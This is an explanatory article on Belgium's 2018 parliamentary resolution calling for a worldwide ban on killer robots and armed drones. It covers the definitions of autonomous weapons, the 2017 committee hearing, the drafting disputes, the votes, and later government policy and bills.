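# Belgium's 2018 parliamentary resolution against killer robots and the debate that followed

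## What autonomous weapons are, and how the question reached the Belgian parliament (2013 to 2017)

On 19 July 2018 the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of Belgium's federal parliament, asked the federal government to work for a worldwide ban on killer robots and to make sure the Belgian armed forces never use them in military operations.

"Killer robot" is the campaigners' name for a fully autonomous weapon. Lawyers and diplomats use the term "autonomous weapon system". The International Committee of the Red Cross has a widely used definition of the term, which covers any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions, meaning that it can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. Attacking includes any use of force, whether it neutralises, damages or destroys the target. Autonomy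 in other functions does not count, so an aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person picks the target and orders the shot.

An ordinary armed drone therefore falls outside the definition, because a remote pilot flies it and decides when to fire. Automatic defence systems are harder to classify. Denis Jacqmin of GRIP, a Brussels research institute for peace and security, suggested a way to do so at a hearing in December 2017. Vandenput and Thiery (2018) record the hearing in detail in *Voorstel van resolutie om de inzet van “killer robots” en gewapende drones*, their report for the Chamber's Defence Committee. In his scheme, an automatic weapon responds mechanically to a trigger, as a landmine does when someone steps on it. An automated weapon follows a programme when something in its surroundings changes, and its users know beforehand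 what it will do. Many missiles are of this kind. An autonomous system receives a mission, and nobody can fully foresee how it will carry out that mission.

On this scale, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a warship is an automated weapon. But it has to react faster than any sailor can, and once switched on it may find and attack targets on its own. Read literally, the Red Cross definition of an autonomous weapon seems to cover it too. Much of the Belgian argument depends on this overlap.

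Jacqmin explained that some NGOs had proposed getting round the problem by asking how much control a person keeps. With a human "in the loop", the system acts only after a person does. With a human "on the loop", a person follows the mission and can still correct or stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the machine acts alone. Campaigners usually demand meaningful human control, which means that a person understands the critical functions well enough, and has enough influence over them, to decide on the use of force and answer for it. How much understanding and influence this requires is still disputed.

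States discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular kinds of weapon. After several informal meetings of experts, the member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject in December 2016. The member states decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up a new ban.

A Belgian resolution is much weaker than a treaty or a law. The Chamber uses it to ask the government to do something, but the government has no legal duty to comply. A law binds the government and can also bind manufacturers, dealers and the police.

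### The mines precedent and the campaign

Belgium had already been the first country to ban antipersonnel mines by national law and the first to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, in 2006. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, dates the mines ban to 1996, while other accounts give 1995. International treaties followed, on mines in 1997 and on cluster munitions in 2008. In an appeal to the Belgian parliament on 30 May 2018, Human Rights Watch credited Belgium with a leading role in the mines treaty and active support for the cluster munitions treaty.

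Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons conclude from this that a small country can start the process toward a treaty. The parallel is imperfect, because mines and cluster munitions were already in arsenals and legislators could describe them. Blinding laser weapons are a closer match, since states banned them before any army used them. Speakers at the hearing mentioned them more than once.

According to PAX's *Killer Robots*, the organisation first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011 and in 2013 joined other NGOs in setting up the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition, which wanted a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using the weapons. In Belgium, PAX worked for a resolution with its Flemish partner, Pax Christi Vlaanderen. Vredesactie, another peace organisation, joined Pax Christi Vlaanderen and others in signing an appeal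 for a ban in May 2021, in Le Soir's *Carte blanche* (2021).

Pax Christi Vlaanderen also published an opinion poll. PAX reported that more than 60 per cent of Belgians favoured a ban, but did not name the pollster, the date or the question, so the figure shows little more than broad sympathy. The poll is easy to confuse with a later Ipsos survey for the international campaign, which covered 26 countries and dates from December 2018, after the resolution. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 61 per cent of the Ipsos respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 22 per cent supported it.

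The campaigners had some reason to expect the government to listen. In 2015 the defence minister, Steven Vandeput, had said that the prospect of fully autonomous weapons gave him "cold shivers", and Human Rights Watch quoted the remark to parliament three years later.

### The Ecolo-Groen proposal of December 2016

Benoit Hellings and Wouter De Vriendt, of the joint French- and Dutch-speaking green group Ecolo-Groen, filed the first text, a draft resolution, on 12 December 2016. *Proposition de résolution relative à l’interdiction de la recherche, la production* (Hellings and De Vriendt, 2016) called for a ban on researching, producing, trading and using fully autonomous weapons. It followed Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, in defining these as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.

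They conceded that no such weapon existed yet. As evidence of the trend, they cited the X-47B, an American prototype drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself but carried no arms. They also cited a South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea, which could identify people and shoot at them but needed an operator's order to fire.

Most of the text is a legal argument. The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and take every feasible precaution. Hellings and De Vriendt doubted that a machine could do any of this, and cited a 2011 Red Cross warning that programming a weapon to apply the law might prove impossible. They also invoked the Martens clause, a rule first written down in 1899, under which custom, the principles of humanity and the public conscience still protect people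 where no treaty covers a case.

Hellings and De Vriendt were thinking of the police as well as the army. Killing an enemy fighter can be the first option in war, but under human rights law a police officer may kill only to protect life, after every other means has failed. A weapon that a government buys for the battlefield could later be used at a demonstration, and if it killed unlawfully there, victims would not know whether to hold a politician, an officer, a programmer or the maker to account. Hellings and De Vriendt also set out the opposing case, that such weapons might spare soldiers and police officers, save money, analyse information faster and never attack civilians out of fear or anger. They considered these gains speculative and thought that a government with no troops at risk would resort to force more readily.

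The Defence Committee first discussed the draft on 10 May 2017. Vandenput and Thiery report that at the hearing that followed, Hellings stressed that the draft was a resolution, not a bill, and was meant to push the government in a certain direction. He described it as a trial run and as the first time anyone had raised the subject publicly in the federal parliament.

### The hearing of 6 December 2017

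The committee heard eight speakers in two sessions. A few hours beforehand, 88 Belgian researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence published an open letter asking the federal government for a national ban, according to The Brussels Times' *Scientists call for prohibition of “killer robots” in open letter*. They warned that the weapons would make wars more likely, feed an arms race and leave it unclear who was responsible if a machine got out of control. Human Rights Watch later put the number of Belgian signatories at 116. It may have confused the letter with a separate international one from 116 company heads, including Elon Musk, or more Belgians may have signed afterwards.

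Nicolas Lange, from the defence ministry's legal directorate, opened with the case against a ban. He said autonomous systems differ in how long they can run alone, how far they reach, where they operate and what force they carry, and a blanket ban would cover some weapons that comply with the law of war. Fully autonomous weapons did not exist, he said, and perhaps never would. A loose definition might also restrict civilian technology. Lange saw possible benefits in autonomous weapons, since a machine processes targeting data quickly, feels no anger or wish for revenge, and can keep soldiers out of danger. He considered unpredictability one of the main drawbacks, especially in weapons that learn and reprogram themselves. Armed groups might also acquire such systems, but he thought a ban would do nothing to stop them because the components are legal and easy to use.

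Belgium had already proposed its own definition to the expert group in Geneva that year. As Lange presented it, a fully autonomous weapon system has these features:

- full autonomy, from the decision through to the use of lethal force;
- the capacity to identify a target and aim at it without any human intervention;
- no clearly defined relation of authority between human and machine over the intention to use lethal force;
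- no possibility of switching it to remote control or deactivating it;
- behaviour of which people have only limited knowledge;
- the capacity to redefine its own mission.

The French and Dutch versions of the report by Vandenput and Thiery treat this list differently. In the French version, a system must meet these points to count as fully autonomous, while in the Dutch version they are points to take into account. If all six are conditions, the definition excludes any weapon with a working off switch, and an army seems unlikely to buy a weapon without one. Lange himself said that uncontrolled machines fit badly into a chain of command.

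He saw no gap in responsibility. He argued that a human will always designate the targets, so the commander answers for the choice, much as a commander today may be liable alongside soldiers who break the law while carrying out an order. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's own definition, in which the machine identifies the target without a human. Jacqmin replied that the person who activates a system can bear responsibility only if that person fully understands it. Filippo Santoni de Sio, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, added that making someone responsible does not mean anyone can trace the responsible person in the chain of command after something goes wrong.

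The ministry's other safeguard was legal review. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check new weapons against international law. In Belgium, the manager of a weapons programme sends a request to the head of the ministry's legal service, who puts it to a commission of military and civilian staff. The commission's opinion goes to the Chief of Defence, the country's highest-ranking officer. The possible outcomes are to use the weapon, refuse it or use it on conditions. The commission considers human rights law as well as the law of war, and it can review a weapon again if it changes significantly. Lange said that with this procedure in place, existing law was sufficient.

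Alain Top, of the Flemish socialist party sp.a, answered that regulation could not settle which weapons may exist in future, whereas a ban would draw a clear line. Each state also reviews only its own weapons, so the Belgian commission, however careful, has no say over what Belgian soldiers may one day face. Lange replied to the example of blinding lasers that they were illegal by their nature, while nobody could yet say whether autonomous weapons would break the law, because nobody had defined them precisely.

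Georges Heeren, speaking for the technology industry federation Agoria and its defence branch BSDI, argued that the greens' definition of autonomous weapons would cover systems that had existed for thirty years. He gave the examples of missiles on Belgian warships that could select their targets autonomously, and some air-launched missiles that sought out a target and could not be called back. He said the definition would also, in a sense, cover a riot dog trained to attack people out of uniform. He argued that a human always decides to activate the system, and that whoever makes that decision remains accountable. He wanted such systems to be certified, as cars are, and tested to see whether they make fewer mistakes than their operators.

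The point about missiles was the strongest part of this argument, since De Vriendt could only reply that his text did not aim at existing automated systems, which states his intent but does not fix the definition. Heeren was less convincing on hacking. He first said that nobody could hack a fully autonomous system because it has no link to an operator, but after members objected, he accepted that any system can be attacked during development or operation.

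Jacqmin did not firmly favour either regulation or a ban. He said the widest definition of autonomous weapons risked forbidding existing systems that cause no trouble, while the narrowest might forbid machines that will never exist without addressing the real problems. If states chose to regulate, they could confine the weapons to places with few civilians, such as the deep sea, space or a demilitarised zone. They could also rule out self-learning, require that the weapon can always be switched off, and allow its use only where a human cannot act. He noted that soldiers seemed unenthusiastic about autonomy, since crews did not use the fully autonomous mode that several missiles had.

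In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov averted a catastrophe by disbelieving an automated warning of a nuclear attack. The greens Hellings and De Vriendt took this as proof that a human must stay in the loop. Santoni de Sio, who supported a ban, thought they had partly misread the example, because Petrov was also able to understand the system and motivated to question it. He contrasted Petrov with a driver who had died in a Tesla on autopilot, present at the wheel but not in control. A rule that merely requires a person somewhere in the process would miss such cases, which can also arise with semi-autonomous weapons. This is a serious objection to Heeren's single act of activation and to much of the ministry's confidence in the commander.

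All four speakers in the second session wanted a ban, for different reasons. Danny De Schreye, who had worked on artificial intelligence at KU Leuven for 35 years, argued that a weapon allowed to decide to kill must also be able to decide not to. That takes moral judgement, which in turn requires common sense and general knowledge of the world. He said researchers in 2017 had no idea how to build such general intelligence, though he expected it within twenty or thirty years. His second argument would apply even if machines became that capable. Any morality they developed would rest on an intelligence fundamentally unlike ours, just as a chess computer plays nothing like a human champion, and he wanted weapons built on it forbidden as well.

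Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, also looked beyond current technology. He argued that only humans are full moral agents, and that a machine that cannot fear for its own life or risk it should not take someone else's. He granted that a missile shield benefits from reacting at machine speed, but warned that speed could itself start an arms race. He saw little use in a purely national ban and thought Belgium should press for international cooperation.

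Bram Vanderborght, professor of robotics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, endorsed the proposal in full but suggested narrowing it. He wanted the text to mention the intention to kill, so that an autonomous system might still "neutralise" a threat such as a terrorist's home-made drone. Top thought that letting machines neutralise people, such as demonstrators, went too far. Vanderborght worried most that self-learning systems are black boxes whose designers cannot fully explain or verify a life-and-death decision. He also saw failings in human soldiers, saying that only 47 per cent of American soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines in Iraq had thought that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He concluded that humans and machines decide better together.

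Daniel Kayser of PAX gave the fullest account of meaningful human control. He said an operator must take part in the decision on each attack, have adequate information about the situation on the ground and enough time to decide, and know how the weapon works, so that its effects stay predictable. Kayser thought the greens' definition was right. He said an international ban would do the most good, but that national bans had helped bring about the earlier treaties.

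Committee members drew very different conclusions from the sessions. After the first, Veli Yüksel of the Flemish Christian democrats (CD&V) said that none of the guests was asking for a general ban, and Santoni de Sio corrected him. Tim Vandenput of the Flemish liberals (Open Vld) concluded that a ban would be practically useless. After the second session, Top thought everyone had asked for a ban.

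The inclusion of research looked like the proposal's weakest point, because even supporters had doubts about it. De Schreye said that most of the relevant research also serves many other fields, and that one might at best forbid combining the components. Vanderborght, who cited parcel delivery and driverless cars as other applications, preferred a ban on use, which is easier to define and check and also makes the research less attractive. De Vriendt assured them that he meant only research solely for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The word "research" stayed in the title, and in 2018 the governing parties gave disagreement over research and development as their reason for replacing the greens' text with their own.

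## The resolution of July 2018: two rival texts, the wording and the votes

The greens' draft returned to the Defence Committee on 24 January and 30 May 2018. By the second meeting, its supporters had filed fourteen amendments, mostly to answer two complaints from the hearing, that "fully autonomous weapon" had no agreed definition and that a ban on research might affect civilian technology.

Chabot, Fernandez Fernandez and colleagues (2017), of the French-speaking socialist party PS, proposed in *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een verbod op het onderzoek naar, de vervaardiging* to quote the Red Cross definition and add the words "in their critical functions" to the requests. They liked the definition because it was broad and covered some weapons already in service as well as future ones. They also wrote that the automatic systems on Belgian frigates posed no problem as long as the navy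 used them within strict limits. They based those limits on the rest of the Red Cross document, which covers the setting, the type of target and the weapon's range. The words they wanted to add included none of these limits, so a government that followed the amended requests literally would have had to seek a ban on the frigates' own defences.

The greens tried another approach on 29 May. In *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een verbod op het onderzoek naar, de vervaardiging*, De Vriendt and Hellings (2018) wanted Belgium to argue for negotiations on an additional protocol to the CCW. The protocol would ban, in advance, the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapon systems "without meaningful human control over their critical functions". Under this wording, a weapon could still be banned if a person did no more than switch it on. But the amendments still lacked a precise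 definition, because they did not specify how much control is meaningful.

On research, the greens offered an exemption for civilian autonomous technology, and for weapons technology in which an operator keeps meaningful control. They compared this with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons but not civilian chemistry. They also proposed a new title that replaced "research" with "development" and dropped "trade".

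### Why the governing parties refused

The Flemish nationalist N-VA, the French-speaking liberal MR, CD&V and Open Vld governed Belgium at the time. Their members did not defend killer robots. Vandenput and Thiery report that Karolien Grosemans (N-VA), who chaired the committee, called machines that kill without anyone having to answer for it absolutely unacceptable. But in January she said that neither the draft nor the amendments made clear what such weapons could do or what role a human would have. Vandenput asked whether the draft was about a single weapon or a whole network.

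In May, De Vriendt answered that a precise, internationally accepted definition did exist, and cited the Red Cross's. Vandenput preferred to wait for a definition that states had agreed on. Since states in Geneva decide by consensus, that could take a very long time.

Vandenput was firmer still about research. He said that the internet began as a US defence department project, that the same screen can go into a home computer, a cockpit or a tank, and that a killer robot is made of many such parts. He added that companies, often small university spin-offs, do most of the research, and that a ban would show contempt for them. Hellings countered that GPS also came out of military research but began as a way of finding one's position, not as a weapon.

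The dual-use objection had some force, and the greens never fully answered it. De Vriendt said on 30 May that research was unacceptable if it led to the development of a killer robot. That test is hard to apply to an image-recognition laboratory, which may not know how its work will be used. Later in the meeting, Peter Buysrogge (N-VA) asked whether the greens accepted research that might lead to killer robots and opposed only their development. Hellings replied that they wanted to ban the development of autonomous lethal weapons, not of artificial intelligence as such, just as most people accept civilian nuclear technology but want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. This did not settle where research ends and development begins. Vandenput's further argument, that humans would still have written the software of a robot that decides to kill, was weaker. It implies that no weapon is ever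 fully autonomous, yet he said his party also opposed weapons that decide on life and death by themselves.

At the meeting of 30 May, Buysrogge and Hendrik Bogaert (CD&V) proposed further talks to reach a consensus, and Hellings welcomed the offer. But on 15 June six members of the governing parties signed their own text, with Buysrogge as lead author, and they filed it on 27 June. When the committee met on 4 July, Hellings complained that they had waited through four discussions of his draft and then filed a new text instead of amending his. Stéphane Crusnière (PS) called the new text a step backwards. The committee voted 9 to 2 to use it as the basis for discussion.

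### The four requests

In a note attached to the proposal, Buysrogge and colleagues said they wanted to prevent Belgian Defence from using the products of research and innovation to kill people in war, without slowing that work. They argued that only people can limit the suffering war causes, so people must stay closely involved in the violence and feel the full weight of their responsibility. They also thought that Belgium did not need to wait for other countries.

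The requests are more cautious than that. The committee did not amend them, and they appear unchanged in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Résolution visant à interdire l’utilisation, par la Défense belge, de robots tueurs* (2018).

In request 1, the Chamber asks the government to take part in international working groups, especially those under the CCW. There it should work towards an internationally recognised definition of "killer robots" and help determine which weapons will fall under it. Little in this request was new, because Belgium was already taking part in the Group of Governmental Experts and had proposed a definition there. The greens had wanted the government to press for negotiations on a treaty text.

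In request 2, the Chamber asked the government to campaign in international forums, with like-minded countries, for a worldwide ban on the use of fully automated killer robots and armed drones. The Chamber set no deadline and named no treaty or forum in which to pursue the ban.

Request 3, the only one that directly concerns Belgium's own weapons, asks the government to ensure that Belgian Defence never deploys killer robots in military operations. "Never" is strong wording, but its effect depends on the definition of "killer robots", which the Chamber had just asked diplomats to work out.

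In request 4 the Chamber asks the government to support the development and use of robot technology for civilian purposes. Richard Miller (MR) told the committee that this made it clear that the text excluded the military options. But request 4 does not ban military robots, so a government could follow it in full while also paying for weapons research.

The resolution does not define killer robots, and its terms for them are inconsistent. In the recitals, which give its reasons, the Chamber calls the subject of the 2017 hearing "fully autonomous weapons" and that of the expert group "lethal autonomous weapon systems". Request 2 uses "fully automated". On the scale that Jacqmin had given the same committee, "fully automated" describes an existing missile defence system better than the unpredictable machine that worried most of the speakers.

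### Production, possession and the police

Research, production, trade and possession are also missing from the requests. Bogaert told the committee on 4 July that "ban" also covered production, and research and development for military purposes. Alain Top (sp.a) objected that none of this was in the requests, and asked why the authors would not add production and possession, as Belgium had done for antipersonnel mines. Bogaert repeated his reading. Buysrogge said that a worldwide ban on use naturally included production, and that the promise never to deploy killer robots obviously ruled out buying or owning them.

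These answers are evidence of what two of the text's backers meant. Buysrogge was its lead author, and the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Proposition de résolution visant à interdire l’utilisation, par la Défense belge* (2018) added Bogaert as a co-author on 5 July, the day after the debate. But the resolution's wording gives their answers little support. Request 2 is for a ban on "use", and request 3 is about deploying weapons in operations. An army can own a weapon for tests, training or deterrence without deploying it, and a factory can build one that only foreign armies will use. The recitals cite the 1997 mines treaty as a model, and that treaty's full title lists use, stockpiling, production and transfer separately.

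Bogaert's reading also fits badly with the reasons given for filing a second text. He had just told the committee that the governing parties filed it because members disagreed about research and development. Buysrogge said the weak point of the greens' draft was that it ruled out research and development. If "ban" already covered military research, the new text would forbid much the same research as the greens' amended draft, which exempted civilian work. The explanatory note supports the narrower reading, since it targets use by Belgian Defence and includes a promise not to hinder research.

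Hellings objected that a Belgian company or university could still develop such a weapon and sell it to someone other than Belgian Defence. Miller replied that the competent governments supervise arms exports very strictly, so adopting the resolution would make it impossible to export killer robots from Belgium. But the Belgian regions license most arms exports, and the Chamber addressed its resolution to the federal government. Hellings also thought that Belgium would have little credibility abroad without a ban at home. He compared its position to taking part in talks on banning nuclear weapons while hosting them on its own soil. As a better example, he cited the German coalition agreement of February 2018, which he said called for a national ban. But his own amendment described the agreement as a commitment to outlaw autonomous weapons without human control worldwide.

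The resolution also omits the police. Request 3 applies only to Belgian Defence in military operations. Hellings asked what would happen if the police or security services wanted such weapons, and mentioned the semi-automatic weapons that Israeli security services already used. Vandenput and Thiery record no answer. A worldwide ban on use might cover the police, depending on how states wrote it, but in the meantime the resolution would not stop a Belgian interior minister from buying an autonomous weapon.

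### The armed drones in the title

The full title refers to a ban on the use of killer robots and armed drones by Belgian Defence, but request 3, which would carry out the ban, covers only killer robots. The text therefore contains no request for the government to keep armed drones out of the Belgian forces.

Armed drones do appear in request 2, but the Dutch and French texts differ. In the Dutch, the government should seek a ban on the use of "volledig geautomatiseerde 'killer robots' en gewapende drones". "Fully automated" comes before "killer robots" and may or may not also apply to the drones. If it doesn't, Belgium should work for a worldwide ban on all armed drones, including those controlled by a pilot. The French has "robots tueurs et de drones armés totalement automatisés", where the adjective directly follows the drones, so ordinary armed drones fall outside the request.

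Buysrogge's own explanation supports the French version. He told the committee that the proposal would ban automated killer robots and automated armed drones, applying the adjective to both. Hellings also took the drones to be fully automated, and objected that they were then just one type of autonomous weapon and needed no separate mention.

In the recitals, however, the Chamber cites two resolutions about drones that people fly. One is a UN Human Rights Council resolution of March 2014 on civilians harmed by "remotely piloted aircraft" or armed drones in counter-terrorism operations. The other is a European Parliament resolution of February 2014 that sought to bring armed drones under arms control. The authors' note mixes the subjects further. It uses "killer drones" as another popular name for killer robots, then moves straight on to armed drones in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia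 and Iraq.

The intention was probably to cover only automated drones, since the lead author described it that way, and the broader Dutch reading looks like an accident of word order. The drafting was not very careful in general. The French version dates the 2008 convention on cluster munitions to 2018, and nobody corrected the mistake between the filing and the final vote. Hellings suspected that the mention of drones served a political purpose. He asked whether the proposal was connected to the approval in February 2018 of a purchase of drones that could be armed. Vandenput and Thiery record no answer to that question either.

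The greens had distinguished between fully autonomous weapons and armed drones from the start, with Hellings and De Vriendt describing the former in 2016 as a step beyond the drones of the day. The European Parliament also made the distinction in a resolution of September 2018, which defined autonomous weapons and excluded remotely operated systems. A Dutch member of parliament questioned her defence minister about that resolution (Belhaj and Bijleveld-Schouten, 2018, *Vragen van het lid Belhaj (D66) aan de Minister van Defensie*).

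### Three weapons under the text

Suppose the crew of a Belgian frigate switches on an automatic defence system, which then detects and shoots down incoming missiles. Read literally, the Red Cross definition covers this system. If "killer robot" in request 3 has the same meaning, the navy would not be allowed to use the system in any operation. Nobody on the committee wanted this. Hellings himself had said in May that he had no objection to artificial intelligence in radar and defence installations that search for targets.

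The frigate is easier to exclude under the authors' note, which describes robotised weapons that might in future kill people mechanically. The frigate's system already exists, and it fires at missiles rather than people. But such a system may also be able to fire at an aircraft with a crew. Whether it then becomes a killer robot depends on what the sailors allow it to do, and the resolution has no rule about that.

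A remotely flown armed drone is a simpler case, because it has a pilot and so falls outside every definition before the committee. Belgian Defence may buy, arm and use it without violating request 3. But on the broader Dutch reading of request 2, Belgium would also have to campaign for a worldwide ban on its use.

The hardest case is a munition that circles over an area until its sensors find something that matches a stored target, such as a type of vehicle, and then dives on it. Under the Red Cross definition this is an autonomous weapon, and request 3 would rule out its use in Belgian operations. The defence ministry had presented a different definition at the hearing. If a weapon must meet every point of that definition to count as fully autonomous, a munition that the operator can call back, or that cannot redefine its own mission, does not count, and Belgian soldiers may use it.

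On 4 July, Hellings gave another definition of a fully autonomous lethal weapon: a device that serves to injure or kill, decides to act on the basis of an algorithm and can learn by itself. A munition with a fixed list of targets does not learn, so it would fall outside the greens' definition. Whether the army may use such a munition depends on the definition chosen, which the resolution leaves to later talks. If a person has to confirm each target before the munition dives, it is much more like an ordinary drone, although that person may have only seconds and a poor image to judge by.

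### The votes of 4 and 19 July

The committee members agreed on more than their speeches suggested. On 4 July they adopted all seven recitals and request 1 unanimously. Requests 2, 3 and 4 each passed with 9 votes for and 4 abstentions, and the text as a whole passed with 9 votes for, 1 against and 3 abstentions. Vandenput and Thiery do not name the member who voted against. The greens' draft then lapsed along with its amendments, so the committee never voted on its contents.

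The full Chamber debated the proposal on 17 July and voted two days later. It adopted the resolution with 126 votes for, none against and 12 abstentions, according to the Chamber's roll call. More than forty of the votes in favour came from the opposition, including Crusnière's.

| Group | Members who abstained |
|---|---|
| Vlaams Belang (Flemish far right) | Filip Dewinter, Barbara Pas, Jan Penris |
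| PTB-GO! (radical left) | Raoul Hedebouw, Marco Van Hees |
| Vuye&Wouters (two former N-VA members) | Hendrik Vuye, Veerle Wouters |
| Parti Populaire (French-speaking right) | Aldo Carcaci |
| Ecolo-Groen | Wouter De Vriendt, Benoit Hellings |
| PS | Jacques Chabot |
| sp.a | Alain Top |

The four small groups at the top of the table had no votes in the Defence Committee, and their motives are unclear. De Vriendt, Hellings, Chabot and Top broke with their own groups, whose other members present voted in favour. These four were the opposition members who had worked hardest on the subject. De Vriendt and Hellings had written the rival draft, Chabot had led the PS amendments, and Top had asked for the text to include production and possession. Most likely, they broke with their groups because they considered the text too weak. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Integraal verslag* (2018),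 the verbatim record of the sitting, shows that only Top and Chabot spoke on the resolution at the vote itself.

Nobody voted against the resolution, but some later accounts wrongly call the vote unanimous. Others date the resolution to June 2018, probably because the proposal was signed and filed that month. The most misleading claim is that Belgium banned killer robots in 2018. The Chamber made a request to the government and changed no law, so the vote did not affect whether making, selling or owning such a weapon was legal. The Brussels Times article *Commission rejects Groen proposal to ban 'killer robots'* correctly describes a resolution, but places it in the Swedish Parliament and credits only the four governing parties.

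The resolution does not address the financing of killer robots. Miller, Thiery and Kattrin Jadin of MR filed a separate proposal on that subject, DOC 54 3219, on 5 July, the day after the committee vote. The Chamber did not vote on it on 19 July, and it is unclear whether any committee took it up afterwards.

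## The government's response and the first attempts at a law (July 2018 to the June 2024 election)

Within weeks of the vote, the office of the defence minister, Steven Vandeput, confirmed that Belgium might join a project Estonia had started with Latvia and Finland to develop an uncrewed military ground vehicle, according to The Brussels Times' *Ministry of Defence interested in robot project*. Major General Marc Thys, who commanded the land forces, said that soldiers sometimes have to carry at least 30 kilograms and could use an "intelligent mule". He acknowledged that the vehicle might be armed, but promised to stay away from killer robots and respect parliament's decision.

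The resolution allowed him to do both, since remotely controlled vehicles and armed drones are not autonomous weapons. Alexander Mattelaer of the Egmont Institute, a Brussels foreign policy institute, warned that someone could interfere with the communications link. A vehicle that loses contact with its operator has to stop or carry on alone, so an army that expects interference has a reason to make its vehicles more autonomous.

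### Definition first

Didier Reynders, by then minister of both foreign affairs and defence, set out Belgium's diplomatic approach in March 2019, just before a week of talks in Geneva. He said autonomous weapons created a "humanitarian and ethical problem". The Brussels Times reported that he wanted states to agree first on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, and then to look for an international approach with broad and varied enough support among states to have a real effect.

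The Chamber had also put the definition first, but it had asked the government to campaign for a ban with like-minded countries. Reynders set a harder condition, that a ban have varied support. That presumably requires agreement from some of the states developing these weapons, which have the least reason to give it.

Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg submitted a joint "food for thought" paper to the Group of Governmental Experts, hoping to help states decide which autonomous weapons to ban and how to regulate the subject. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, a report on the session, summarises one of their criteria as whether a system can, without any human intervention, run through a targeting cycle whose final aim is to apply lethal force. Taken alone, this criterion is close to the Red Cross definition. Unlike the ministry's 2017 definition, it does not depend on whether the weapon has an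 off switch. Delegations also disagreed about whether a weapon had to be lethal to count, a question that came up again in the Belgian parliament.

Later in 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. Belgium contributed the one on human-machine interaction, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the GGE* (2025), a presentation by ISMLLW-BE, the Belgian branch of a society for military law. "Interaction" is a weaker word than "control", since a person who tests a weapon in a factory also interacts with it. The weaker word probably made the principle easier for states to accept. In 2020 Belgium joined nine other states in a commentary on four of the principles.

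### The complaint about a non-binding declaration

Some politicians accused the government of disregarding the resolution almost immediately. Two Flemish socialists made this charge before Ecolo-Groen, with which it is usually associated. In *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de Wapenwet*, a bill they signed in December 2018, Van der Maelen and Top (2019) wrote that Belgium had argued for a non-binding political declaration at a UN conference in Geneva, despite the Chamber's request. In February 2019 Wouter De Vriendt of Ecolo-Groen told the Defence Committee that Belgian diplomats had reportedly ignored the resolution at UN talks in August 2018, according to the committee's report on that bill, also titled *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de Wapenwet* (Buysrogge, 2019). Kris Verduyckt, another Flemish socialist, copied Van der Maelen and Top's sentence into a new bill later that year, and Aerts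 and Maouane (2024) repeated the charge for Ecolo-Groen in *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van de wet van 8 juni 2006*.

None of them quoted a Belgian statement or named a document, so the repetitions add little to the original claim. The claim is plausible, because a political declaration was a serious option at the time. In March 2019 Digital Watch listed one among the approaches under discussion, together with a binding treaty, guidelines or a code of conduct, and better application of existing law. If Belgium argued for a declaration, it was asking for less than the Chamber wanted, since a non-binding text cannot ban anything. But Van der Maelen and Top overstated the resolution when they wrote that it called for a treaty. The Chamber had asked for a worldwide ban on use and left the form open, so the government could have defended a declaration as a first step.

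The charge fits the following years less well. In *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 3*, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the Geneva talks closely, counted Belgium "to some extent" among the European states taking a stand for law and morality in March 2019. In 2021 the greens themselves called Belgium a proactive and reliable partner in the expert group. Aerts and Maouane did not date the Geneva conference, so a reader in 2024 could easily have taken an accusation about 2018 for a description of current policy.

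### Belgium in the chair

A new coalition that included the greens and the socialists took office in autumn 2020. Its agreement of 30 September committed Belgium to take the initiative on a regulatory framework for fully autonomous weapon systems and to aim for an international ban. *Voorstel van resolutie betreffende een internationaal verbodsverdrag op dodelijke autonome wapensystemen* (Defossé, 2021) notes that Belgium became chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on 15 April 2021. The group had to produce consensus recommendations for an "operational and normative framework" by the end of that year.

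In September the Belgian chair proposed a text that described the features of autonomous weapons, attached prohibitions and positive duties to them, and included a paragraph on ethics. Major Dirk Naessens, a member of the Belgian negotiating team, told the Defence Committee that reactions were divided. *Verslag van de eerste lezing* (Ponthier, 2024), the committee's report on Verduyckt's bill, includes his account. The chair revised the text for a last session in December, but states did not agree on substantive recommendations. The treaty's review conference later that month extended the talks without opening negotiations on a ban.

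Because the chair needed consensus, the failure is weak evidence of what Belgium itself wanted. In December 2023 Belgium voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. The vote supported further work but did not commit Belgium to a particular ban.

### Two bills and a second resolution

Van der Maelen and Top's bill, DOC 54 3494, would have added a single item, "killer robots", to the list of prohibited weapons in the Weapons Act. According to its summary, this would have banned making, trading and using them, which would have filled most of the gaps the opposition had found in the 2018 resolution. But only the explanatory note defined the term, as "autonomous weapon systems that can select and attack a target without meaningful human control".

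At the committee meeting of 6 February 2019, Peter Buysrogge (N-VA), the lead author of the 2018 resolution, supported the principle but objected that the bill was too imprecise and might hold back research. Top offered to move the definition into the bill. Buysrogge answered that he preferred a worldwide ban because a national one would have little impact. Top thought waiting for other countries would take far too long, and expected little from a caretaker government in the meantime.

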